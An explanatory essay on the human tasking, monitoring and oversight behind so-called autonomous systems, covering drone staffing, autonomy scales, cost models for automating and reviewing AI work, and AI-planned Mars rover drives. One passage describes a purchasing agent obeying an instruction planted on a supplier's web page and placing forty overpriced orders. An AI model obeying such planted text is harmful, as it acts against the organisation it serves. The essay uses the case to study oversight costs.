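# Human tasking, monitoring and oversight of systems called autonomous

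## What it means to call a system autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task by itself once a person has activated it. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015), gives roughly this definition, and its title shows the range of machines the word can cover, from a robot vacuum cleaner to the killer robot of the films. Engineers also apply the word to spacecraft, driverless taxis and software that writes software. People still give such systems their goals, watch many of them at work and use the results, although "full autonomy", the usual phrase for the far end of the range, suggests a machine that no longer needs people. Military drones are a good example of this human work because the US armed forces and their analysts have published figures for how many people it takes.

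### Drone patrols and the people behind them

A more automated aircraft can need a larger staff. The Predator and the Reaper are remotely piloted aircraft that the US Air Force has used mainly to watch the ground and sometimes to fire on it. The Global Hawk, also uncrewed, flies higher, does more of its own flying and only gathers intelligence. The Air Force counts these aircraft's work in combat air patrols. For Predators and Reapers, one patrol means four aircraft taking turns so that at least one is always over the target area. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an undated news item, such a patrol took about 170 people, while a Global Hawk patrol took about 260, some 160 of them imagery analysts.

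These figures date from when the Air Force still flew Predators, a fleet it retired in the late 2010s, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021). *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017), a set of slides by the retired Air Force general David Deptula, gives a breakdown by role. It lists "~200" people for a Predator or Reaper patrol, in three groups that add up to 210.

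| Group | People | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 54 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 8 maintainers, 16 in leadership |
| Launch and recovery | 61 | 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators, 55 maintainers |
| Analysis of the data | 95 | 30 on video, 12 on signals intelligence, 16 on weapons and tactics, 14 maintainers, 23 in leadership |

(The launch and recovery roles come to 63, not 61. The slide leaves the difference unexplained.)

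According to The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, which has nearly the same numbers, mission control flies the aircraft over satellite links and is in constant contact with commanders, analysts and lawyers. A local crew handles take-off and landing. Analysts, some of whom may be private contractors, review the video and pass on anything noteworthy.

One aircraft on station needs ten pilots in mission control because a flight can last 16 hours or more, and rules on duty time and rest require the pilots to work in shifts. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from a Washington think tank, gives a second reason for the large crew. A signal takes about half a second to travel from the ground station to the aircraft and back via a high satellite, too long for landing by hand. So another pilot and another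 sensor operator (who runs the cameras) stand by near the runway throughout the flight.

Many people in the field have drawn a stronger conclusion, that unmanned aircraft need more people than manned ones. *The autonomy paradox* (2011), in Armed Forces Journal, uses its title to describe how systems meant to reduce the need for operators end up requiring more manpower to support them. Air Forces Southern's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* lists the claim that these aircraft require less manpower as a myth, and gives a figure of nearly 200 airmen per patrol. Lt. Col. Rob Perrin, a former navigator about to retrain as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie".

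"Per sortie" matters there, because a drone that outlasts its crew uses several crews in one flight but also delivers several crews' worth of flying. Counting staff by squadron gives a different picture. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the military staff of a standard squadron of 12 aircraft. A Reaper squadron had 380 people in the unit itself and 1,020 including support and overhead. The figures were 420 and 1,260 for the F-16, a crewed fighter, and 290 and 1,600 for the Global Hawk. By this count, a Reaper squadron needs slightly fewer people than an F-16 squadron, while a Global Hawk squadron needs fewer in the unit but more overall.

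The drones do even better per flying hour. At its peak the Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours per aircraft per year, against 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance planes, and CSIS found that its personnel cost per flying hour was considerably lower than theirs. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped pay for that brief. But the Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* also suggests that drones have lower recurring costs per flying hour, though it cautions that the advantage may shrink when the price of the aircraft is included.

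The paradox holds for a single flight but mostly fails for an hour of flying. The total number of people still rose, because commanders used the drones to meet demand that crewed aircraft had never been able to meet and kept flying the crewed aircraft as well. U-2 spy planes, for instance, flew a steady 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawk fleet's hours rose past 32,000.

Analysts are the largest part of the Global Hawk's staff, if the staff includes everyone needed to fly the aircraft and turn its images into something a commander can use. CSIS argues that analysts should not count against drones, since the same cameras on a crewed plane, flown for the same time, would produce as many images. That seems right for anyone choosing between a drone and a crewed plane, but it does not change how many people the drone needs.

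Later evidence on staffing is mostly about unfilled posts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) that the Air Force had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets. By mid-2024 it had enough to give crews regular time away from combat, which officials attributed to high retention and reduced requirements. This evidence doesn't show whether a patrol still takes 170 or 200 people, so neither figure can be assumed to be current.

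### Four kinds of human work

The Air Force moved from terms such as "unmanned" to "remotely piloted aircraft" because people had taken the older terms to mean total autonomy, according to a study from the Mitchell Institute (2017), an air-power think tank. Yet the Pentagon's definition of an unmanned aircraft system included "the necessary equipment, network, and personnel to control an unmanned aircraft", as quoted by Norton (2016) in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*.

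Fixed names help distinguish the different things those personnel do. Tasking is giving a system its goal, limits and resources. Monitoring is observing what the system does, live or from records, without necessarily acting on it. Oversight is monitoring with the authority and practical ability to correct, stop or overrule the system. Use of output is what people or organisations do with the result, whether they accept it, act on it, sell it or discard it.

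*Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, by Air Force writer Christian Clausen, describes how airmen from five career fields contribute to a drone patrol before the aircraft takes off. A joint combatant commander issues an order, which goes down the chain of command to a squadron's operations director. Staff find the crews, the ground stations and a site for launch and recovery, and circulate airspace plans and rules of engagement. An analyst briefs the crew on the type of mission, possible targets, the armed groups in the area and the terrain, and forecasters check the weather.

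Once the aircraft is in the air, the ground station receives its position and condition, and the pilot who reads them is monitoring it. The pilot also has oversight because he can turn the aircraft round. An analyst elsewhere who watches the video can report to mission control but cannot control the aircraft. Air Force Reserve Command describes crews who track targets in rotating shifts and stand ready to strike at a moment's notice. At that point, oversight includes deciding whether to fire.

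A system can continue a task that people gave it even when a failed communication link prevents them from overseeing it. A Global Hawk that loses contact with its operators can finish the mission, return home, land and turn itself off, according to U.S. Air Forces Central. Nobody can correct it until contact returns.

The 160 imagery analysts belong mainly under use of output. An Air Force spokesman, Maj. Richard Johnson, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that turning the Global Hawk's data into "decision-quality intelligence information" was manpower-intensive. Commanders and troops then act on that information. But the boundary of this category is unclear, because reading aerial images is a trained skill, much like flying, and a machine might take over part of it. Only the commanders would then be using the output.

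Maintainers fuel, repair and inspect, which fits none of the four roles. Deptula's table lists 77 of them, more than any other trade. Their work is part of the remaining human work, meaning all the labour a system still needs after a machine has replaced the specialist. An account of autonomy based only on who gives the orders would leave them out, as would most arguments about humans "in the loop".

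### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

A Global Hawk without its link seems very autonomous in one sense and hardly at all in another. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is the freedom to choose one's own course without outside control. A machine can have either without the other, since it may be competent to act alone but lack permission, or have permission but lack the competence.

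One paper charts a machine's competence against its freedom to act and identifies a problem in each corner. A machine low on both is a burden because somebody has to look after it constantly. If it has much freedom but little competence, people tend to trust it too much. If it is competent but tightly controlled, they rely on it too little, as NASA did with the early Mars rovers, which it micromanaged because failure would have cost so much. When a machine is high on both, the people around it may not understand what it is doing or what it will do next.

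The lost Global Hawk is self-directed in the sense that it is free from intervention, but it did not choose its mission. Some researchers whom Bradshaw and colleagues cite would reserve the word "autonomy" for machines that generate their own goals. By that standard, the aircraft is not autonomous, no matter how well it lands.

Competence also depends on the job. A household thermostat does its one task without help or orders, but it would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore call "autonomous system" a misnomer, strictly speaking, because no machine or person performs competently in every situation. They add that even a Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous, depends heavily on his team and on the wider mission.

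### Why one scale of levels misleads

Engineers have often ranked autonomy in levels, from full human control to a machine acting alone. Most of these scales go back to Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA, which provided terms for describing how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment. Later planners turned his levels into a roadmap, as though each level were harder to achieve than the last and a vehicle operated at only one level at a time.

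The ladder assigns a machine only one number, but the distinction above needs two. Under-reliance calls for giving the machine more freedom and over-trust calls for giving it less, yet a machine in either condition might fall in the middle of the ladder. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it is often unclear which of two actions should count as "higher". A drone can hold its course by itself while one person points the camera and another decides about weapons.

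Scharre objects on similar grounds, but uses three dimensions instead of two: whether people can intervene, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it makes. A land mine and a toaster are both simple, and both work with nobody in the loop after activation. Only the kind of decision explains why the mine worries people more. He also calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term, because a machine is autonomous only with respect to some function. A self-driving car, for example, drives itself, but a person still picks the destination. He would ask instead whether a system has enough autonomy to do its job.

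*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the US Secretary of Defense, recommends that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The Board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and thought they drew attention to the computer and away from how computer and operator work together. It proposed instead that designers state openly which cognitive functions go to the machine and which to a person. The division may differ by rank, since a sensor operator, a team leader and a mission commander have different decisions to hand over, and it may change between take-off, the main part of a mission and landing. The Board therefore treats autonomy as a division of work inside a larger human-machine system, and counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous.

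The Board thought the military was using too little autonomy, and it wanted single operators to manage several aircraft. Its explanation for the heavy staffing of drones makes that staffing seem less inevitable. The Pentagon had rushed prototypes to war, troops used them in ways nobody had planned, and the services added people to work around the gaps. About a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones worked on sensor data, and the Board saw room for automation there, as well as in piloting and maintenance. It warned against what it called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the surrounding work.

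The Board's claim that all autonomous systems "are supervised by human operators at some level" is weaker than it sounds. It is hard to refute because "at some level" could include the engineer who wrote the limits into the software. Oversight, as defined earlier, requires somebody who can step in, and Scharre's classification includes a category for machines that nobody can interfere with once they are running.

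### The specialist-work account

One account, which may be called the specialist-work account, treats autonomy as a division of work. It holds that a system counts as "fully autonomous" mainly when a machine does skilled work that used to need a trained person, such as driving, planning a route, programming or managing a shop, and does it at lower total cost, counting the people it still needs. An organisation still decides what the work is for and uses the results. On this view, "full" describes how completely the machine has replaced the specialist and does not imply that no people are involved.

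According to Deptula's slides, the Air Force needed 570 pilots to fly 50 patrols, with ten for each patrol and 70 more for aircraft in transit. Deptula projected that the number would fall to 250 if one pilot could handle several aircraft, and to 150 if half the patrols were also automated. These reductions apply only to pilots. Commanders would still order the patrols, and somebody would still have to look at the pictures.

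This account combines ideas from several sources, none of which states it in this form. The economic motive appears in Bradshaw and colleagues, who observe that a main reason for pursuing full autonomy is to cut staff, because salaries are the largest share of the costs. CSIS describes remotely crewed systems as a way to substitute technology for labour, which saves more money as labour becomes more expensive. The division of functions comes from the Defense Science Board, and the point that a person still chooses the mission or the destination comes from Scharre.

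Some of them would disagree with this account. Scharre rejects the term "full autonomy", though tying it to one specialist's job partly answers his objection. Bradshaw and colleagues would doubt that the specialist can be removed without changing the remaining jobs, and the cost of new coordination work would offset some of the savings. The Board held that the true value of unmanned systems lay in extending what people can do, by staying aloft without tiring or by going where a person might die. Much of the drone record fits that motive better than it fits saving wages. The account also assumes that people still set the goals and decide what to do with what the machine produces, which could be false in a particular case.

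## The economic case: replacing specialists when it costs less

The specialist-work account depends on a comparison of costs. Suppose an organisation has a steady supply of similar tasks and can give each one to a trained person or to a machine. It saves money by choosing the machine when

machine cost + (intervention rate × cost per intervention) + verification cost + expected loss from missed errors

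is less than

specialist's cost + expected loss from the specialist's errors.

Every term is an average per task. The machine's cost includes equipment, computing and a share of development costs. The intervention rate is how often a person has to help, correct or stop the machine, and the verification cost is the cost of checking whether an output is good enough to use. An expected loss is the chance that a bad result gets through, multiplied by the damage it does. The comparison should also include the specialist's errors, because leaving them out would hold the machine to a standard that no person meets.

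The inequality has no term for deciding what the work is for or for using the result. An organisation pays for both whether a specialist or a machine does the work, so these costs cancel, though exactly only if the machine needs no more instruction than the specialist did. If new coordination work appears around the machine, as Bradshaw and colleagues would expect, it adds to the machine's cost.

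### A cheap machine that loses

Suppose a manufacturer needs its safety manuals translated. A human translator charges $300 per manual and leaves a serious mistake in 1% of them. Each serious mistake costs the company $5,000. Translation software costs $2 per manual, but in 10% of manuals it garbles something so badly that an employee has to spend $60 worth of time fixing it. It also leaves a serious mistake in 8% of manuals. For $280 per manual, a bilingual reader will compare the two texts line by line and find three quarters of those serious mistakes.

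| Cost per manual | Translator | Software, checked | Software, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $300 | $2 | $2 |
| Interventions | – | $6 | $6 |
| Checking | – | $280 | – |
| Expected loss from errors | $50 | $100 | $400 |
| Total | $350 | $388 | $408 |

The software does the translator's work for less than a hundredth of the price but still costs more overall. Making it free would save only $2. Cheaper checking would help much more, and the checked software would be the cheapest option if the reader charged less than $242. The ranking would also change if a serious mistake cost $500 instead of $5,000. The total would then be $305 for the translator, $298 for the checked software and $48 for the unchecked software, so the company would have little reason to pay for checking.

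The company might also pay for more accurate software. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build. More data and computing improve the system predictably but with diminishing returns, so going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the remaining work. The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be. For a firm acting alone, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, mostly in part.

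That result depends heavily on who pays for development. When one supplier spreads the cost over every firm with the same task, much more work becomes worth automating, and the firms that adopt the system typically automate most of the task. A company that rents a general-purpose model is closer to this case than to that of a firm building its own, so the 11% probably understates what is worth automating now, even within computer vision. The figure also comes from a calibrated model rather than records of what firms did.

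### Why a small change in ability can cause a jump

The inequality treats the organisation as a single decision-maker, but an employee often decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to read what comes back. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that employee's choice. The worker picks *d*, the probability of delegating a task, and *s*, the effort put into checking. Let *w* be the worker's chance of doing the task correctly, *m* the AI's chance, and *q(s)* the chance that checking exposes an error the AI has made. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The overall chance of success is then

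(1 − *d*)*w* + *dm* + *d*(1 − *m*)*q(s)w*

where the terms stand for tasks done by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and repairs. The worker weighs this against the effort of working, checking and redoing. More checking finds more errors, but each extra bit of effort finds fewer than the last.

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with *d*, so the worker does best to delegate every task if delegating one more raises the payoff, and none if it lowers it. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything unchecked, or delegates everything and checks it. A small change in ability can change the worker's whole routine if it moves the value of delegating from just below zero to just above it.

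In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Delegating without checking loses the worker 1.4 units on average but saves the effort of doing the task. A worker whose effort amounts to 1.3 units will therefore do the task by hand, while a slightly slower worker, whose effort amounts to 1.5, will delegate everything. If the slower worker is also bad at spotting errors, checking isn't worth the trouble, and the success rate drops to 65%. The employer, for whom success is worth 26 units, loses 2.6 units and gets back less than half a unit in saved effort.

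A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, unchecked delegation costs the worker only 0.7 units, so somebody whose effort costs 1 unit now delegates too, and that person's results fall from 75% to 70%. Better checking can also backfire at first. As the worker at 1.3 units gets better at finding errors, there comes a point where delegating with checks just beats working by hand. By the formulas in the example, this worker then starts delegating everything at once and checks with nearly half the maximum effort, but catches only about 18% of the AI's errors and succeeds about 70% of the time. (The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gentler, because checking effort starts from zero and grows.)

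The jumps depend on the model being linear in *d*. If the model also includes a cost that grows with the square of *d*, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change becomes smooth. An organisation with many different employees would also see a gradual shift overall, even if each person switched abruptly.

The paper's only real data come from an illustration in radiology. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts' diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time per case. In the terms of the paper's model, the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. But the fall in accuracy amounts to two cases, and the researchers present the exercise as a way of fitting data to the model, not as a test of it.

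### How much to leave unreviewed

An organisation that sets the policy itself can choose a share of actions to review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for the cost. Let *a* be the share of an AI agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *b* a measure of how far errors spread. The expected cost per action is

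*T(a)* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*).

The book explains *b* with a story about a purchasing agent. A supplier's web page contains an instruction for any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order. Each unreviewed action does more harm when the actions around it are also unreviewed, which is why *a* appears twice in the harm term.

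Raising *a* slightly saves *c* in review and adds *h* + 2*bha* in harm. The cost is lowest where the two are equal, at

*a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*bh*).

With *c* = 1, *h* = 0.3 and *b* = 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so people should review about 22% of them. If errors do not spread (*b* = 0), the formula no longer applies, and people should review everything if harm exceeds the cost of review and nothing otherwise.

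| Share of actions unreviewed | Cost when *h* = 0.3 | Cost when *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Full autonomy is cheapest whenever *h* is no more than *c*/(1 + 2*b*), which is 0.25 here. As the right-hand column shows, Darapaneni and colleagues are therefore only sometimes right that, when harm per action is below the cost of review, "some autonomy pays, but full autonomy does not". At *h* = 0.2, the formula gives an impossible share of 1.33, so the best choice is to review nothing.

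Even at *h* = 0.3, the advantage of keeping some review is small. Going from full review to none saves 0.25, and choosing the right amount instead saves another 0.02. If a review team's fixed cost were more than about 2% of the cost of a review per action, the organisation would do better to abolish the team. It's hard to know how often real systems are in this position because, as the authors say, nobody has estimated the formula's parameters.

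The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error, so that a reviewed action does no harm. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work they review, and the organisation wants 80% of its output to be right. Reviewing everything would raise accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 84%. The organisation needs a rise of 25 points, so people must review at least 85% of the output. It could not reach a target of 85% correct however many reviewers it hired.

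Good review also makes it hard to tell when review can stop. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer who checks all its work catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished output is right. A manager who sees only the finished output might conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. Azevedo calls this masking, and he proposes recording the agent's success rate before correction and using that rate to decide how much freedom the agent gets.

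### The objection that checking becomes the bottleneck

If machines keep getting cheaper and checking does not, verification will become the largest cost in the inequality. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this point (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer finds out within moments that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. More experienced experts judge faster, but checking costs more if their wages rise faster than their speed.

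Tasks then fall into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, which moves them from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't make them cheaper to verify, which would move them from right to left. The runaway risk zone, at the top right, therefore grows. Verification may even get more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and automation removes the junior jobs where they would have learned.

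Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm will often automate even tasks in that zone and skip the checking, because other people bear part of the damage. In the translation example, suppose the manufacturer pays for only half the harm its faulty manuals cause. The translator then costs the manufacturer $325, the checked software $338 and the unchecked software $208. It will choose the unchecked software, although the full cost to everyone is still $408 against $350.

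This is a strong objection to any claim that firms will keep people in oversight roles because it pays. It does not refute the inequality, since the firm is still choosing what is cheapest for itself, but the "lower total cost" could be lower only for the firm.

But the theory assumes part of its conclusion. It assumes that computing power lowers the cost of automation and, in the basic model, has no effect on the cost of verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, Catalini and colleagues classify it as execution instead of verification, so verification will always look like something only people can do. They also count unchecked work as adding nothing to productive labour, although a correct translation is useful even if nobody has checked it.

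Other models reach more conditional conclusions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) agrees that agents make work cheaper to produce and assemble but not equally cheap to defend. It adds that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should get easier as they improve. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for verification and do not necessarily spend too little on it. Underspending is a clearer problem when firms' AI agents add to a shared risk of losses, and moving some money from AI capacity to verification then makes society better off.

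### Can machines do the checking?

Catalini and colleagues reject the reply to this objection that machines can take over checking like any other skilled work, and they call AI-led verification an illusion. They argue that if the AI that checks has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, the measured cost of checking will fall while undetected errors accumulate.

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents built on large language models, recommends measuring how often the checker accepts work that is wrong. If an AI makes mistakes in 5% of its tasks, a checker that approves everything will be right 95% of the time and catch none of the mistakes. It matters just as much whether the checker tends to miss the same errors the AI makes. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of tasks and a checker misses a tenth of those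 errors. Then 1% of tasks go out wrong. If the checker instead misses six in ten because the same things mislead it, 6% go out wrong, and the organisation may still believe the figure is 1%.

Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. However, answering a multiple-choice question differs from reviewing another model's answer, and a model might detect in review a mistake it would have made itself.

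Studies of AI reviewers have had mixed results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested two models on research manuscripts from a single venue, judged them useful for generating comments but unsuitable for scoring or screening papers. It also suggested that a pair of different models might do better than either alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that AI judges miss defects when they cannot see the evidence for them, and that a system that automatically revised its work in response to unreliable feedback could make it worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, however, reports that a judge able to inspect the intermediate steps was as reliable as human evaluation on 55 software development tasks.

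Some researchers are already using computing power for verification because they have run short of human checkers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that AI can now produce papers much faster than people can referee them. These researchers want a verifier that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rarely rejecting a correct one. Strictness is particularly important because their systems build new results on earlier ones, so a false result that gets through spoils later work. This is the same spread of errors that *b* measures.

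The reply therefore works for some tasks and not others. Machine checking is most convincing when it relies on something independent of the AI that did the work, such as a test that runs the code, a physical measurement or, in the strongest case, a program that checks formal proofs. It is weaker when another model only evaluates the same text. Catalini and colleagues' objection still holds where good evidence takes years to arrive, as with a business strategy, because neither kind of checker can get that evidence sooner.

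### Who handles the hard cases

Many organisations already limit their need for experts by giving them only the problems that others cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a model of such firms. Workers attempt problems of varying difficulty and pass the ones they can't solve to a "solver", who knows more. Each request takes some of the solver's time, so a solver can support more workers when they ask less often.

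The number of AI agents one person can support depends mostly on the intervention rate, which is how often the agents need help. If answering one request takes half as long as a whole task, a human solver can support about three and a half agents that solve 42.5% of problems alone, or more than thirteen that solve 85%. *The Turing Valley* (2024) explains that a pair produces more when one party tries first and passes on only its failures than when both attempt every problem, because the second spends no time on problems the first can solve. Deptula's projection of one pilot handling several drones follows the same logic.

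Ide and Talamàs call an AI autonomous if it can do the work itself as well as advise, and non-autonomous if it can only advise. An autonomous AI with a worker's level of knowledge takes over routine tasks and moves some people into problem-solving. One with a solver's level of knowledge moves people into routine work, where they can send hard problems to the AI. So replacing a specialist with AI doesn't necessarily leave a human expert in charge of a team of machines.

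Total output is higher when AI can work autonomously, because limiting it to advice would leave some computing power idle. But the least knowledgeable people earn more when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs, while the most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI that does routine work for them. A firm that chooses the cheaper arrangement can therefore raise output while leaving some of its workers worse off.

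The model leaves out two things that matter for the specialist-work account. The first is the confident wrong answer, the main danger in the other models. In this model, a worker or machine that fails to solve a problem always knows it has failed, so verification requires no resources. The second is where the work comes from, which Ide and Talamàs state the model does not address. The model therefore cannot show that people will go on choosing the work.

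### Three predictions

If the specialist-work account is right, organisations should adopt an autonomous system when its total cost, including all the remaining human work, falls below the specialist's. The machine's price or skill alone should predict adoption poorly. The account would be weakened if firms kept using systems that cost more than the people they replaced, with no prospect of the cost falling, or if they widely refused systems that were clearly cheaper. It has to allow for expected cost reductions because investors often fund years of losses, but this allowance also makes a failed prediction easier to excuse. The trend in human work per task therefore matters as much as its level.

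The account also predicts that people will still assign the tasks and use the output after the specialist is replaced. None of the models establishes this, because each assumes an organisation that already has work to do and wants the results. The prediction would be wrong if a system chose its own goals, or if other machines acted on its results without any person deciding to rely on them, and competition might push firms towards such systems. It could also fail less obviously, if people give the orders but the orders lose their meaning as agents pass them on. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover in a chain of agents loses 3% of the original intent, ten handovers lose 26%.

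A final prediction is that human oversight will shrink where errors do little harm or are easy to detect. Easier detection can at first lead people to check more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which participants checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker who gets better at finding errors first puts more effort into checking, because it becomes worth doing, and after a certain point needs less and less. The prediction concerns this later stage, when a quick look or an automatic test is enough.

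Catalini and colleagues also expect oversight to shrink, but only where it costs too much. The two views differ most over tasks whose errors are expensive and slow to appear. Under the specialist-work account, firms would keep paying people to watch these tasks if they bore the cost of the errors. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to escape enough of that cost that they release the work unchecked.

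## Mars rovers: automating the people who plan the route

If one of NASA's Mars rovers gets stuck, the agency bears nearly all of the loss, because it paid for the rover and can't send anyone to free it. If the specialist-work account is right, NASA should automate rover work where that is cheaper and keep paying people to check anything that could end a mission. In December 2025, its engineers let an AI model plan two drives for Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to study the geology and collect samples.

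### How people operate a rover

A science team chooses what to study. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that runs the rovers for NASA, then plan how to reach it. Their drivers, officially called rover planners, study the terrain and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards. The team checks and transmits the commands, the rover drives, and scientists use the images and measurements it sends back.

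Scientists and engineers also negotiate. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small rock that the scientists wanted to grind in July 2025, although its shape suggested it would turn under the drill. The engineers decided that a turning rock might interrupt the work but would not damage the rover, so they went ahead. The rock did move, but the scientists got a patch they could study.

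Nobody can steer the rover live because signals take too long. The round trip takes 8 to 42 minutes (Maimone 2009, *Planetary Rover Systems*), and took about 40 minutes during the December drives. At its usual pace of about 90 metres an hour, Perseverance would have gone some 60 metres between sending a picture and receiving a driver's response. The drivers therefore send a whole plan and learn later how it went.

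### What the rover already did without them

Between waypoints, Perseverance mostly steers itself with AutoNav, software that photographs the ground as the rover drives, builds a 3D map of hazards and picks a path around them. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its distance. The figure for Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in 2004, was about 5%.

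The 90% combines two driving modes. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the rover's first 30 km. AutoNav steered around hazards for 75% of the distance. For another 15%, the software mapped the terrain but the rover followed the path from Earth regardless of the map, and the team counts this as autonomous too. The hazard-avoiding share was still 75% in December 2025, after 42 km. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) therefore overstates the rover's autonomy when it reports that the rover covers almost all its journeys without direct human intervention.

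Software has also taken over part of the scheduling. A ground team used to fix the time of each activity in advance. Since 5 October 2023, a program on the rover has adjusted the schedule to match conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes, though people still decide which activities are worth doing. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the program has cut idle time significantly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

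### Two drives planned by Claude

The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 tested whether an AI could also draw the waypoints. JPL worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and used Claude's ability to interpret both images and text. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude also had photographs from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and data on the slope of the ground.

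Claude used these to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then checked the route for flaws and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This simulation, which the mission uses every day, predicts the rover's position along the route and any hazards it might meet. It also let the engineers confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software.

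The engineers who reviewed the plans made only minor changes, according to Anthropic. In one place, ground-level photographs that Claude did not have showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage, so the drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely than Claude had. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's own images. JPL's description of a route created "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong.

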